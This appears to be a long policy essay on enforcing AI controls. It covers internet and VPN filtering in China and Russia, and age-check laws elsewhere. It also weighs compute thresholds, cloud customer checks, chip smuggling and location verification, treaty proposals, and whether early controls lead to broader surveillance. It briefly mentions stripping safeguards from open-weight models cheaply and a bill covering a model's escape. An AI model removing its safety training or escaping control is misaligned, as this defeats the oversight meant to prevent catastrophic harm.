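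The authorities gave no reason. Matsakis and L-Squared both suspect it was the generative AI rules that took effect that August, which require companies to register public AI services and keep their output within Chinese censorship limits. Almost no model on Hugging Face had been registered. L-Squared also suggests that officials wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms.

L-Squared expected the block to hurt beginners and independent programmers most, because researchers at companies and universities tend to have lawful access to VPNs. Chinese sites were a poor substitute at first. Alibaba's ModelScope had just over 1,000 models, compared with more than 200,000 on Hugging Face, and rival companies seemed reluctant to contribute to it. A search for Meta's Llama returned about 200 results on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, and over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Mirrors inside China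 have since made copies of Hugging Face's files available without a VPN, and Voidly, a guide to blocked services, mentions them as an alternative.

### Russia's successive restrictions

A Russian law that took effect in November 2017 required VPN companies to block the sites on the state's list and Russian networks to block any VPN that refused, but it did not ban VPNs outright, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). A 2018 order forbade internet providers to explain on their block pages how to reach a banned site. After Russia failed to block Telegram, a 2019 law put inspection equipment on every provider's network, under Roskomnadzor's sole control. Courts now fine providers that let traffic bypass it.

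The equipment can slow a service down as well as block it. Roskomnadzor slowed YouTube from 2024 and WhatsApp nationwide from late 2025, and it tightened restrictions on Telegram in February 2026. Meanwhile, the government pressed people to switch to Max, a messenger it backs. According to Mediazona, a technical analysis on a Russian forum in March 2026 found that Max's Android app was reporting to its servers whether the phone had a VPN switched on. The company behind Max denied this.

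Russia banned the promotion of VPNs in March 2024 and began fining advertisers in September 2025. Using a VPN is still legal for most purposes. But since September 2025, courts can fine people who deliberately search for material on the state's list of extremist content, and can treat using a VPN to commit a crime as an aggravating factor.

In 2026 the Russian government began putting pressure on companies that VPN users depend on. At the end of March the digital ministry told more than 20 large internet companies, including the country's biggest bank and its main online shops, to refuse customers who connected through a VPN. It also asked mobile operators to charge extra for foreign traffic above 15 gigabytes a month, but later postponed the charge. In the summer Russia banned hosting companies from serving VPN providers. Under an October proposal, hosts would also have to identify their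 customers and ask what they need servers for, according to The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026).

Later that month, the ministry was considering a cap on every user's foreign traffic, on both home and mobile connections. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains that most VPN servers are abroad, so all of a VPN user's traffic counts as foreign, even visits to Russian websites. Some ordinary traffic would also count as foreign, such as an image on a Russian page that loads from a foreign server. To enforce a cap on individual subscribers, operators would probably have to give Roskomnadzor live information about what their customers do online, an expert told Forbes, according to UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic*. The ministry said it was too early to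 know which measures the final bill would include. The draft budget for 2027 to 2029 sets aside nearly 60 billion roubles, about $730 million, for filtering.

### Approved sites and automatic detection

Russian mobile networks now often carry only approved sites. The authorities began shutting down mobile internet in many regions in 2025, citing Ukrainian drones, and that September they published a "whitelist" of 57 websites that would keep working. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the listed services have their infrastructure in Russia and must share information with state agencies. Network data in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) show that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restriction in July 2026. The figure was about 49% in Moscow and about 12% in three regions on the Ukrainian border. At the end of October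 the authorities restricted mobile internet in the centre of Moscow for two international meetings.

Officials introduced the whitelist as a defence against drones and have since used it against VPNs, as companies that accept VPN users risk losing their place on the list. Because this put an existing power to a new purpose, the whitelist is not a clear case of an enforcement-need slope. Zair-Bek (2026), in *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, regards a full whitelist as the government's fallback in an existential crisis, and thinks the government is for now trying to tighten control without seriously harming the economy.

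Roskomnadzor has also spent 2.27 billion roubles, about $28 million, on a machine-learning system that analyses traffic patterns. Clubic's *Comment la Russie utilise l'IA pour filtrer le trafic Internet* reports that the official description does not mention VPNs, but that a specialist at the digital rights group RKS Global thinks the system could estimate how likely a connection is to use a VPN. In a small test that Clubic describes, three of four private VPN servers became unreachable after between three days and about three months. The fourth was still working after four months, when its owner switched it off.

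Mistakes are a serious problem for this kind of filter. Telecom sources cited by TechRadar say the current algorithms misclassify 5% to 6% of traffic. If one connection in ten is a forbidden VPN and the filter is right about 95% of both forbidden and lawful connections, then out of 1,000 connections it would flag 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 45 of the 900 lawful ones. About a third of the flagged connections would be lawful.

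Russians still rely on VPNs, and some carry several phones to cope with the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). The government created much of this demand by blocking popular services such as WhatsApp, which had more than 100 million Russian users by its owner's count. Few people needed a VPN when the blocked sites were mostly obscure. The state moved from VPN companies to app stores, hosts and operators because people evaded earlier rules, but that evasion explains much less about why it blocked such popular services.

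### Age checks and VPNs in democracies

People evaded Britain's age checks in a similar way, though on a smaller scale. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Visitors can avoid the check by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the regulator, estimated that daily users of VPN apps more than doubled to about 1.4 million within weeks, then fell to around 900,000 by November. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted by 207 to 159 for an amendment that would have required ministers to ban the supply of VPNs to children. The government opposed it and chose to consult the public on whether to limit children's use of VPNs. Any such limit would also require VPN companies to check the ages of their adult customers, many of whom use VPNs for privacy.

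In late 2025 Denmark's culture ministry proposed a ban on using VPNs to watch streaming services unavailable in Denmark or to reach blocked sites, as part of a proposal on copyright rather than age checks. Critics thought the wording could affect ordinary VPN use, and the minister withdrew the ban in December, conceding that it was not precise enough. Courts elsewhere had already ordered VPN companies to block pirate sites, but those orders did not make customers offenders.

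About half of the American states require age checks on pornography sites, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Three states show how differently legislators have treated VPNs:

| State | What the bill said about VPNs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pornography sites must block visitors who use a VPN | Senators removed the clause in February 2026 |
| Michigan | Internet providers must detect and block VPNs, as part of a broad ban on sexual material online | Stalled in committee after its introduction in September 2025 |
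| Utah | Visitors in Utah count as being there even if they use a VPN, and sites may not explain how to use one to avoid the check | Signed in March 2026, in force since May |

A website can often recognise a VPN company's address but cannot see where the customer is. Wisconsin's clause would therefore have made sites turn away VPN users everywhere, including people connecting through an employer or university. Critics pointed this out before senators dropped the clause. Utah's law does not punish users or VPN companies, but sites face a similar difficulty, and a cautious site may check every VPN user's age or refuse them all. The law's ban on instructions resembles the order Russia gave its internet providers in 2018, though Utah's ban covers only sites that have to check ages.

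The British and American proposals fairly clearly attempt to close a gap that people were using or would foreseeably use. Legislators mostly stopped short because VPNs have many lawful users, including large employers. They were also able to stop short because an age-check law can be useful despite a lot of evasion. It can keep most young children away from pornography even if determined teenagers get around it.

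### What a filter would do against model weights

People who read a foreign newspaper or talk to friends on WhatsApp have to get past a filter repeatedly, while a model's weights only have to get through once. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, someone who tries to reach a foreign website every day will succeed only about four times a year. But if 100 people each try once to download a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others can copy the file from that person.

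China's filter can therefore succeed at its main task and still be a poor barrier to weights. If only 1% of the country's more than one billion internet users have a VPN, any one of more than ten million people could bring in a file. Copies could then spread inside the country without using the internet. In the 2010s, when few Cuban homes had an internet connection, distributors delivered about a terabyte of foreign television, films and software around the country every week on portable disks. A terabyte is enough for four copies of Qwen3-235B at one byte per weight.

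Filtering is somewhat more effective against large models. Under the Russian plan for mobile traffic, a user would have had 15 gigabytes of foreign data a month and paid 150 roubles for each further gigabyte. Downloading the 235 gigabytes of Qwen3-235B would have taken about 16 months within the allowance, or cost about 33,000 roubles (about $400) if done at once. That would discourage a hobbyist but not a criminal group. The 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.6, compressed to 13.5 gigabytes for a home graphics card, would have fitted within one month's allowance.

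The Hugging Face block did not keep foreign weights out of China, and the government did not seem to be trying to, since it let lawful VPN users and domestic mirrors continue. The block probably reduced casual use by beginners, at least until Chinese sites improved. It also moved many downloads to companies such as Alibaba, which the authorities can order to remove a model. This shift would help a government enforce a publication ban against most people, because it would again be dealing with a few intermediaries.

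The block also did not stop Chinese laboratories from sharing their work abroad. Lingua Sinica notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek and a state-affiliated research institute all have pages on Hugging Face. In *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI* (2023), Xu cited the loss of the site as one reason for his pessimism. By December 2026, Chinese developers had produced the strongest open-weight models in the world. They might have done better with access to the site, but the block did not prevent them from catching up with most of their competitors.

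A filter would be more effective against a model hosted abroad, because users have to connect to it for every question. Large organisations can still find ways through. According to HRIC, Anthropic says that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks of 2026.

Once weights are inside a country, inspecting internet traffic at its borders does little to stop them from spreading. Filters on domestic networks, such as Russia's or those in some Chinese provinces, might detect large transfers between homes but not copies passed along on a disk. To find those, officials would have to search people's computers, much as the authorities in Xinjiang have examined phones for forbidden apps.

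## Limits on unlicensed training

Unlike a filter, a training licence requirement takes effect before there is a file to copy. It should also be easier to enforce, because few companies make, sell or rent chips in the numbers needed to train a leading model. That advantage lasts only as long as training a dangerous model takes that much hardware, and the amount needed is falling.

### Reports by developers

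Under current law, developers who pass the main compute thresholds have to report to the government, but they don't need permission before training. The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then test the model for serious risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ for most models, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

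A FLOP count is a rough guide to danger, but officials can apply it before a model exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues prefer it to capability tests for that reason, and because tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of.

Developers count their own FLOP and could understate the total, but officials can check it against the hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 13,000 H100s for 90 days. Those chips would have cost around $400 million in 2025, so a developer hiding them would have to hide the purchase, the building and the electricity bill.

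### Know-your-customer checks at cloud companies

A developer can also rent chips. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $70 million, and a cloud company knows which customers spend that much. A know-your-customer rule would require the company to confirm the customer's identity and owners, and perhaps to report very large jobs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

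Congress has considered both weaker and stronger measures. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of advanced chips, much as it has over shipments. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reported in mid-November that this bill had passed the House but not the Senate. JPMorgan analysts think enforcing it could require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In the meantime, the department has its November rule on overseas data centres.

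Nvidia has told buyers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This rule does not limit the size of a training run. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 5,000 of them to one Chinese developer, which could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than the largest Chinese model had used in training by October 2026.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

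American export controls on chips are the closest existing test of this kind of enforcement, and some chips get past them. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At 2025 prices, a billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s, more than twice as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

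Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously denied that anyone was diverting American AI chips to China. On 1 December he told House members in private that it had happened, but did not say the chips were Nvidia's, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later, he acknowledged at a public Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

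Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, drew much of the attention. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, almost four weeks after the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. Nobody has publicly proved that claim, and the department says it followed proper procedure.

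If the allegations against Megaspeed are right, officials were slow to act against a large, identifiable suspect, and the problem was not a lack of power over ordinary people. Officials also had a say in much larger chip sales. By May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted its shipments.

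Export controls depend on knowing where chips are after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department would choose among methods such as site inspections, statements by the companies involved and signals from the chips. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, rightly notes that the text provides for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise. An owner who knows the date can borrow or move chips before the inspectors arrive.

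A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the secret key that signs the chip's reply as the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can have another computer reply in the chip's place. Film studios had the same problem with DVD players, but if each chip has to be broken separately, a smuggler would have to extract thousands of keys.

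The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia's tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

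By early December, House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The Act is a fairly good example of enforcement needs leading to broader powers, since buyers evaded a rule on chip sales and legislators responded by proposing to track the chips. The burden would fall on chipmakers and foreign data centres. The committee's text covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help find an unlicensed training run in the United States.

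### Registers and controls built into chips

A domestic training limit would need a register of chips wherever they are. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, each country would list its chip clusters by location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number, and update the list every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

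Other proposals would change the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues list caps on how much computation a chip can do, and offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new authorisation code. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones could therefore run a finished model but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's software.

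These controls are mostly not ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates chip-based location tracking and chip-based limits on use as low in technological readiness, which on its scale means that no working prototypes exist. Nvidia's announcement suggests that basic tracking has advanced since. Tracking that resists a government trying to defeat it is harder, and Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that it would take another two to five years.

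### Why the threshold has to fall

How fast a threshold has to fall depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. Their 95% confidence interval is five to fourteen months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. They measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the gains from later rounds of training, so the true rate could be higher.

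The table shows where a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to move to keep covering models of the same ability. The last row is a hypothetical fast case. The chip counts assume a 90-day run at the speed Scher and colleagues use, and the prices are from 2025.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years passed | Threshold for the same ability (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Price of the chips |
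|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $400 million |
| 1.8-fold | 4 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $38 million |
| 3-fold | 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 160 | $5 million |
| 5.3-fold | 4 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 17 | $520,000 |
| 16-fold | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 51 | $1.6 million |

At the central estimate, enforcement would have to expand within four years from the largest laboratories to anyone who can rent 160 chips. Renting them for 90 days would cost about $860,000, which a university department or a small company might spend for ordinary reasons, so a cloud company could no longer use the size of bills to identify the few customers worth checking. A customer could also rent 16 chips from each of ten companies, so the companies would have to pool their records. Someone who bought the chips would need about 200 kilowatts to run them, roughly the demand of a supermarket, so their electricity use would be hard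 to tell apart from that of an ordinary business.

There is no reliable count of the sites at each level. The largest public list, which Pilz and colleagues compiled in 2025, has 500 AI supercomputers and covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Scher and colleagues guess that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

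A government that only wants to examine the most capable new models can leave its threshold at 10²⁶ or even raise it. Lowering the threshold makes little sense while people can download better models than the ones it would block. Kimi K2.5, for instance, is free to download, so someone who wants that level of ability does not need to spend millions of dollars on an unlicensed run. A falling threshold is worth enforcing only if a ban on publishing weights is also working, or if the aim is to stop all progress, as in the treaty draft.

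### Training across many sites

A developer can also spread a training run over several places, so that no single site looks large. Google used several of its own data centres, joined by fast private links, to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Training over the ordinary internet is harder. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Volunteers and companies trained it on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers on three continents at once. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. Later runs of this kind have probably been larger.

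The main drawbacks of training a model across distant sites involve time, quality and memory. Prime Intellect reported that its chips were in use about 83% of the time when the servers were on three continents and 96% when they were all in the United States. Slow links force the sites to combine their results less often, which can make the model worse. Each site also generally has to hold a full copy of the model, so sites with little memory cannot help train a very large one. These drawbacks would matter less to a government secretly breaking a treaty than to a company competing on price.

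Each INTELLECT-1 server had eight H100s. The treaty draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16, and counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together. But an inspector who visited a single server would find nothing over the limit. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take about 20 such servers, allowing for lost time. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

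### What four proposals would monitor

The four most detailed proposals are closely related. Three come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, wrote the fourth and took most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. The agreement among the four proposals is therefore weak evidence that the measures would work.

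| Proposal | What it would monitor | How far down it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips, key materials, buyers and the chain of custody | Clusters the size of a data centre, under limits that experts revise | Large runs depend on hardware that passes through a few companies |
| Scher and Thiergart | The location and workloads of AI chips | Possibly fairly small data centres | Several sites can share one run |
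| Scher and colleagues | Chip factories, clusters, training runs and researchers | Clusters above 16 H100s and runs above 10²² FLOP | Unmonitored chips and better methods could each make the limits useless |
| Barnett and colleagues | A menu that includes all of these and the computers of AI researchers | Possibly gaming cards and personal computers | Dangerous models may already have spread, or may need little computation |

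The treaty draft has the most specific limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than several open-weight models of 2025 used. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for inspection and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 16-chip limit fits these thresholds, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, although they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

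The draft would also restrict research. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that officials have to monitor shrinks just as fast. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore covers research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Medical and other specialised uses would remain legal.

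To enforce this, officials would again have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, but estimate that 70,000 people attend the main conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Barnett and colleagues also raise the possibility of tracking researchers' locations and monitoring their computers. They rate the technology for tracking people as ready now, unlike most controls built into chips.

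### Privacy safeguards and objections

All three papers from the institute include some protection for private information. Under the treaty draft, inspectors could read training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not remove storage devices. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews by foreign officials. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would reveal only their general location, and secure processors that would confirm what a chip was doing without disclosing the data.

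The least intrusive methods are generally the least developed. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, so a government that wanted to act quickly would probably begin with inspectors and cameras inside data centres. Having home governments supervise interviews also protects researchers from foreign officials but not from their own government.

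In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, objected to any remote off switch or hidden access in chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would try to use it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip. Nvidia was also defending its sales, and it has since adopted tracking itself. But the comparison is fair for the strongest version, in the treaty draft, which would let a council of governments disable chips remotely. Someone who stole a code for that system could shut down computing for everyone, including hospitals and banks. Location tracking alone carries less risk, since a thief would learn where chips are but could not switch them off.

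The restrictions on research would face constitutional objections in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the secrecy rules for nuclear research as a precedent, but acknowledge that the courts never settled whether those rules violate the First Amendment, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. They also cite the old export controls on encryption, which failed to keep the program PGP in the country. They note that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work.

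Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight, which might leave a handful of people with unmatched power. To limit abuse of their plan, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks that superintelligence is both possible soon and likely to concentrate power. Anyone who doubts either would be weighing a certain expansion of surveillance against a speculative danger.

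### Gaming hardware and ordinary computers

None of the four proposals would start by regulating ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart would probably exclude chips not meant for AI, as current export controls do, and Scher and colleagues set their limit at a level few individuals would reach. Barnett and colleagues do list limits on sales of gaming cards and personal computers, and compulsory monitoring of some hardware. But they hope to exempt consumer machines unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous training needs very little computation, and they give monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating.

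The treaty's limit could affect consumer hardware because it also applies to memory. It covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as 41 RTX 5090 gaming cards would. The definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can repurpose, so the limit might cover a large gaming café. It would also cover a single server with eight 192-gigabyte cards, which can hold a model the size of Kimi K3. The server's owner might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely, even if they never trained anything.

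Limits on training would need to cover single gaming computers later, if at all. If a top gaming card does 40% as much arithmetic as an H100, it could do about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If the computation needed to train a model falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The card would not have enough memory to train a large model by itself, so it would probably take longer than that. Scher and colleagues accept that without limits on research, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

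Governments might have to extend controls to ordinary computers sooner because some model weights are already public. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using released models, so their draft bans only further training of older models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. The ban would not stop people from removing safeguards, which can take less computation than even the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Training at that threshold would cost about $7,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, more than the House chairmen's estimate for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. Scher and colleagues say that if a released model were already capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

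## Whether early controls prevent broad ones or start them

If governments may one day have to control what runs on ordinary computers, they have a reason to act now, while only a few companies can build dangerous models. Opponents of early controls expect dangerous models to spread anyway, and expect governments to respond by extending the controls to everyone else. Both sides want to avoid mass surveillance, but they disagree about which policy makes it more likely.

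### The case for acting before release

Haggstrom (2023), a Swedish blog post, reproduces an English statement of the case for early controls, apparently by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He wants governments to register large data centres and every training run above a set size, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and to halt training if a model's expected abilities threaten human survival. He accepts that this would in effect ban open-weight releases of sufficiently capable models, because anyone can undo their safety training. He argues that if governments did not control the models, they would have to control what people did with them, and that putting dangerous abilities on every computer would "force the policing of every computer". Bostrom's argument about weapons that anyone could make has the same structure.

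Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that early controls need not affect many people. It defends Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to limit AI development together. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and either government could eventually stop the chips remotely. The essay compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register but which most other people hardly notice.

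The essay also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to home raids, street searches and foreign cartels. Xanax is easier to control, largely because a few legal companies make it. Open-weight models from developers beyond the US government's reach are more like cocaine, so Plan A depends on a deal with China. After 2030, the US and Chinese governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search computers for existing ones.

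Plan A also covers the possibility that someone trains a model on phones and home computers. It estimates that matching one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and home computers. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips. But the estimate assumes today's training methods. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the share needed would drop from 5% to 0.06% in four years. Plan A would also make companies publish their research, which would spread better methods faster.

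### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several 2026 proposals in the US Congress would impose controls before models are released. Amodei and others want compulsory safety tests, and the Senate draft from September would add a power to block models that fail. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers of the most advanced models would have to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing them. A company could challenge a block in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, though Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

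Two rival proposals define the blocking power more closely:

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | When it considers the model unsafe; details under negotiation | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | When an activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
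| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | When there is a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has a direct interest in that limit because the Commerce Department cut off its models by letter in June, without asking a judge.

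None of these proposals had become law by early December. President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough, and two weeks later the Senate talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said in November that he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (National Law Review) notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

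Some proposals are already becoming broader. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new ones, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The changes follow an election and a series of AI security incidents. This is not an enforcement-need slope, because nobody has yet had a chance to break the rule.

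A power to block releases could stay narrow as long as the dangerous models came only from a few American companies. Once equally capable Chinese weights were public, Congress would have to accept that the power had failed or extend it to hosting sites and downloads.

### The case that early controls will grow

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, opposed licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that determined groups would train their own models or get existing ones through blackmail, bribery or theft. The most powerful technology would then belong only to those rich enough to build it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and they could become more powerful than any state. Part of this objection applies even if licensing works perfectly, because the licensed companies would still have that power.

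In 2023 Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that licences for powerful models and large data centres would begin a long struggle over control of computing, and that worldwide limits would need intrusive monitoring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that enforcement would have to keep growing as training becomes cheaper. They also think that a society relying on a few developers to keep dangerous models contained is fragile, because one failure leaves everyone else unprepared.

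The controls might also grow without any plan to expand them. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the recent American moves towards restricting open models and limiting access to the best ones as the result of innocuous decisions by laboratories and hurried ones by officials, rather than of scheming or malice. An Astral Codex Ten essay gives another possible example, though it uses it to defend controls. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and to have a third-party laboratory test the chips. The essay argues that Plan A's chip controls would be ordinary, since hardly anyone complained about these rules, but an opponent could answer that hardly anyone noticed them.

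The two sides are estimating different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without early controls there is a 90% chance that a catastrophically dangerous model becomes public within ten years, and a 20% chance that governments then start monitoring private computers. The overall chance of monitoring is 18%. Now suppose that early controls cut the chance of a release to 50% but raise the chance of monitoring after a release to 30%, because an enforcement agency already exists and voters expect it to succeed. The overall chance falls to 15%. If the chance of monitoring after a release rises to 40% instead, the overall chance is 20%, and the controls have made monitoring more likely.

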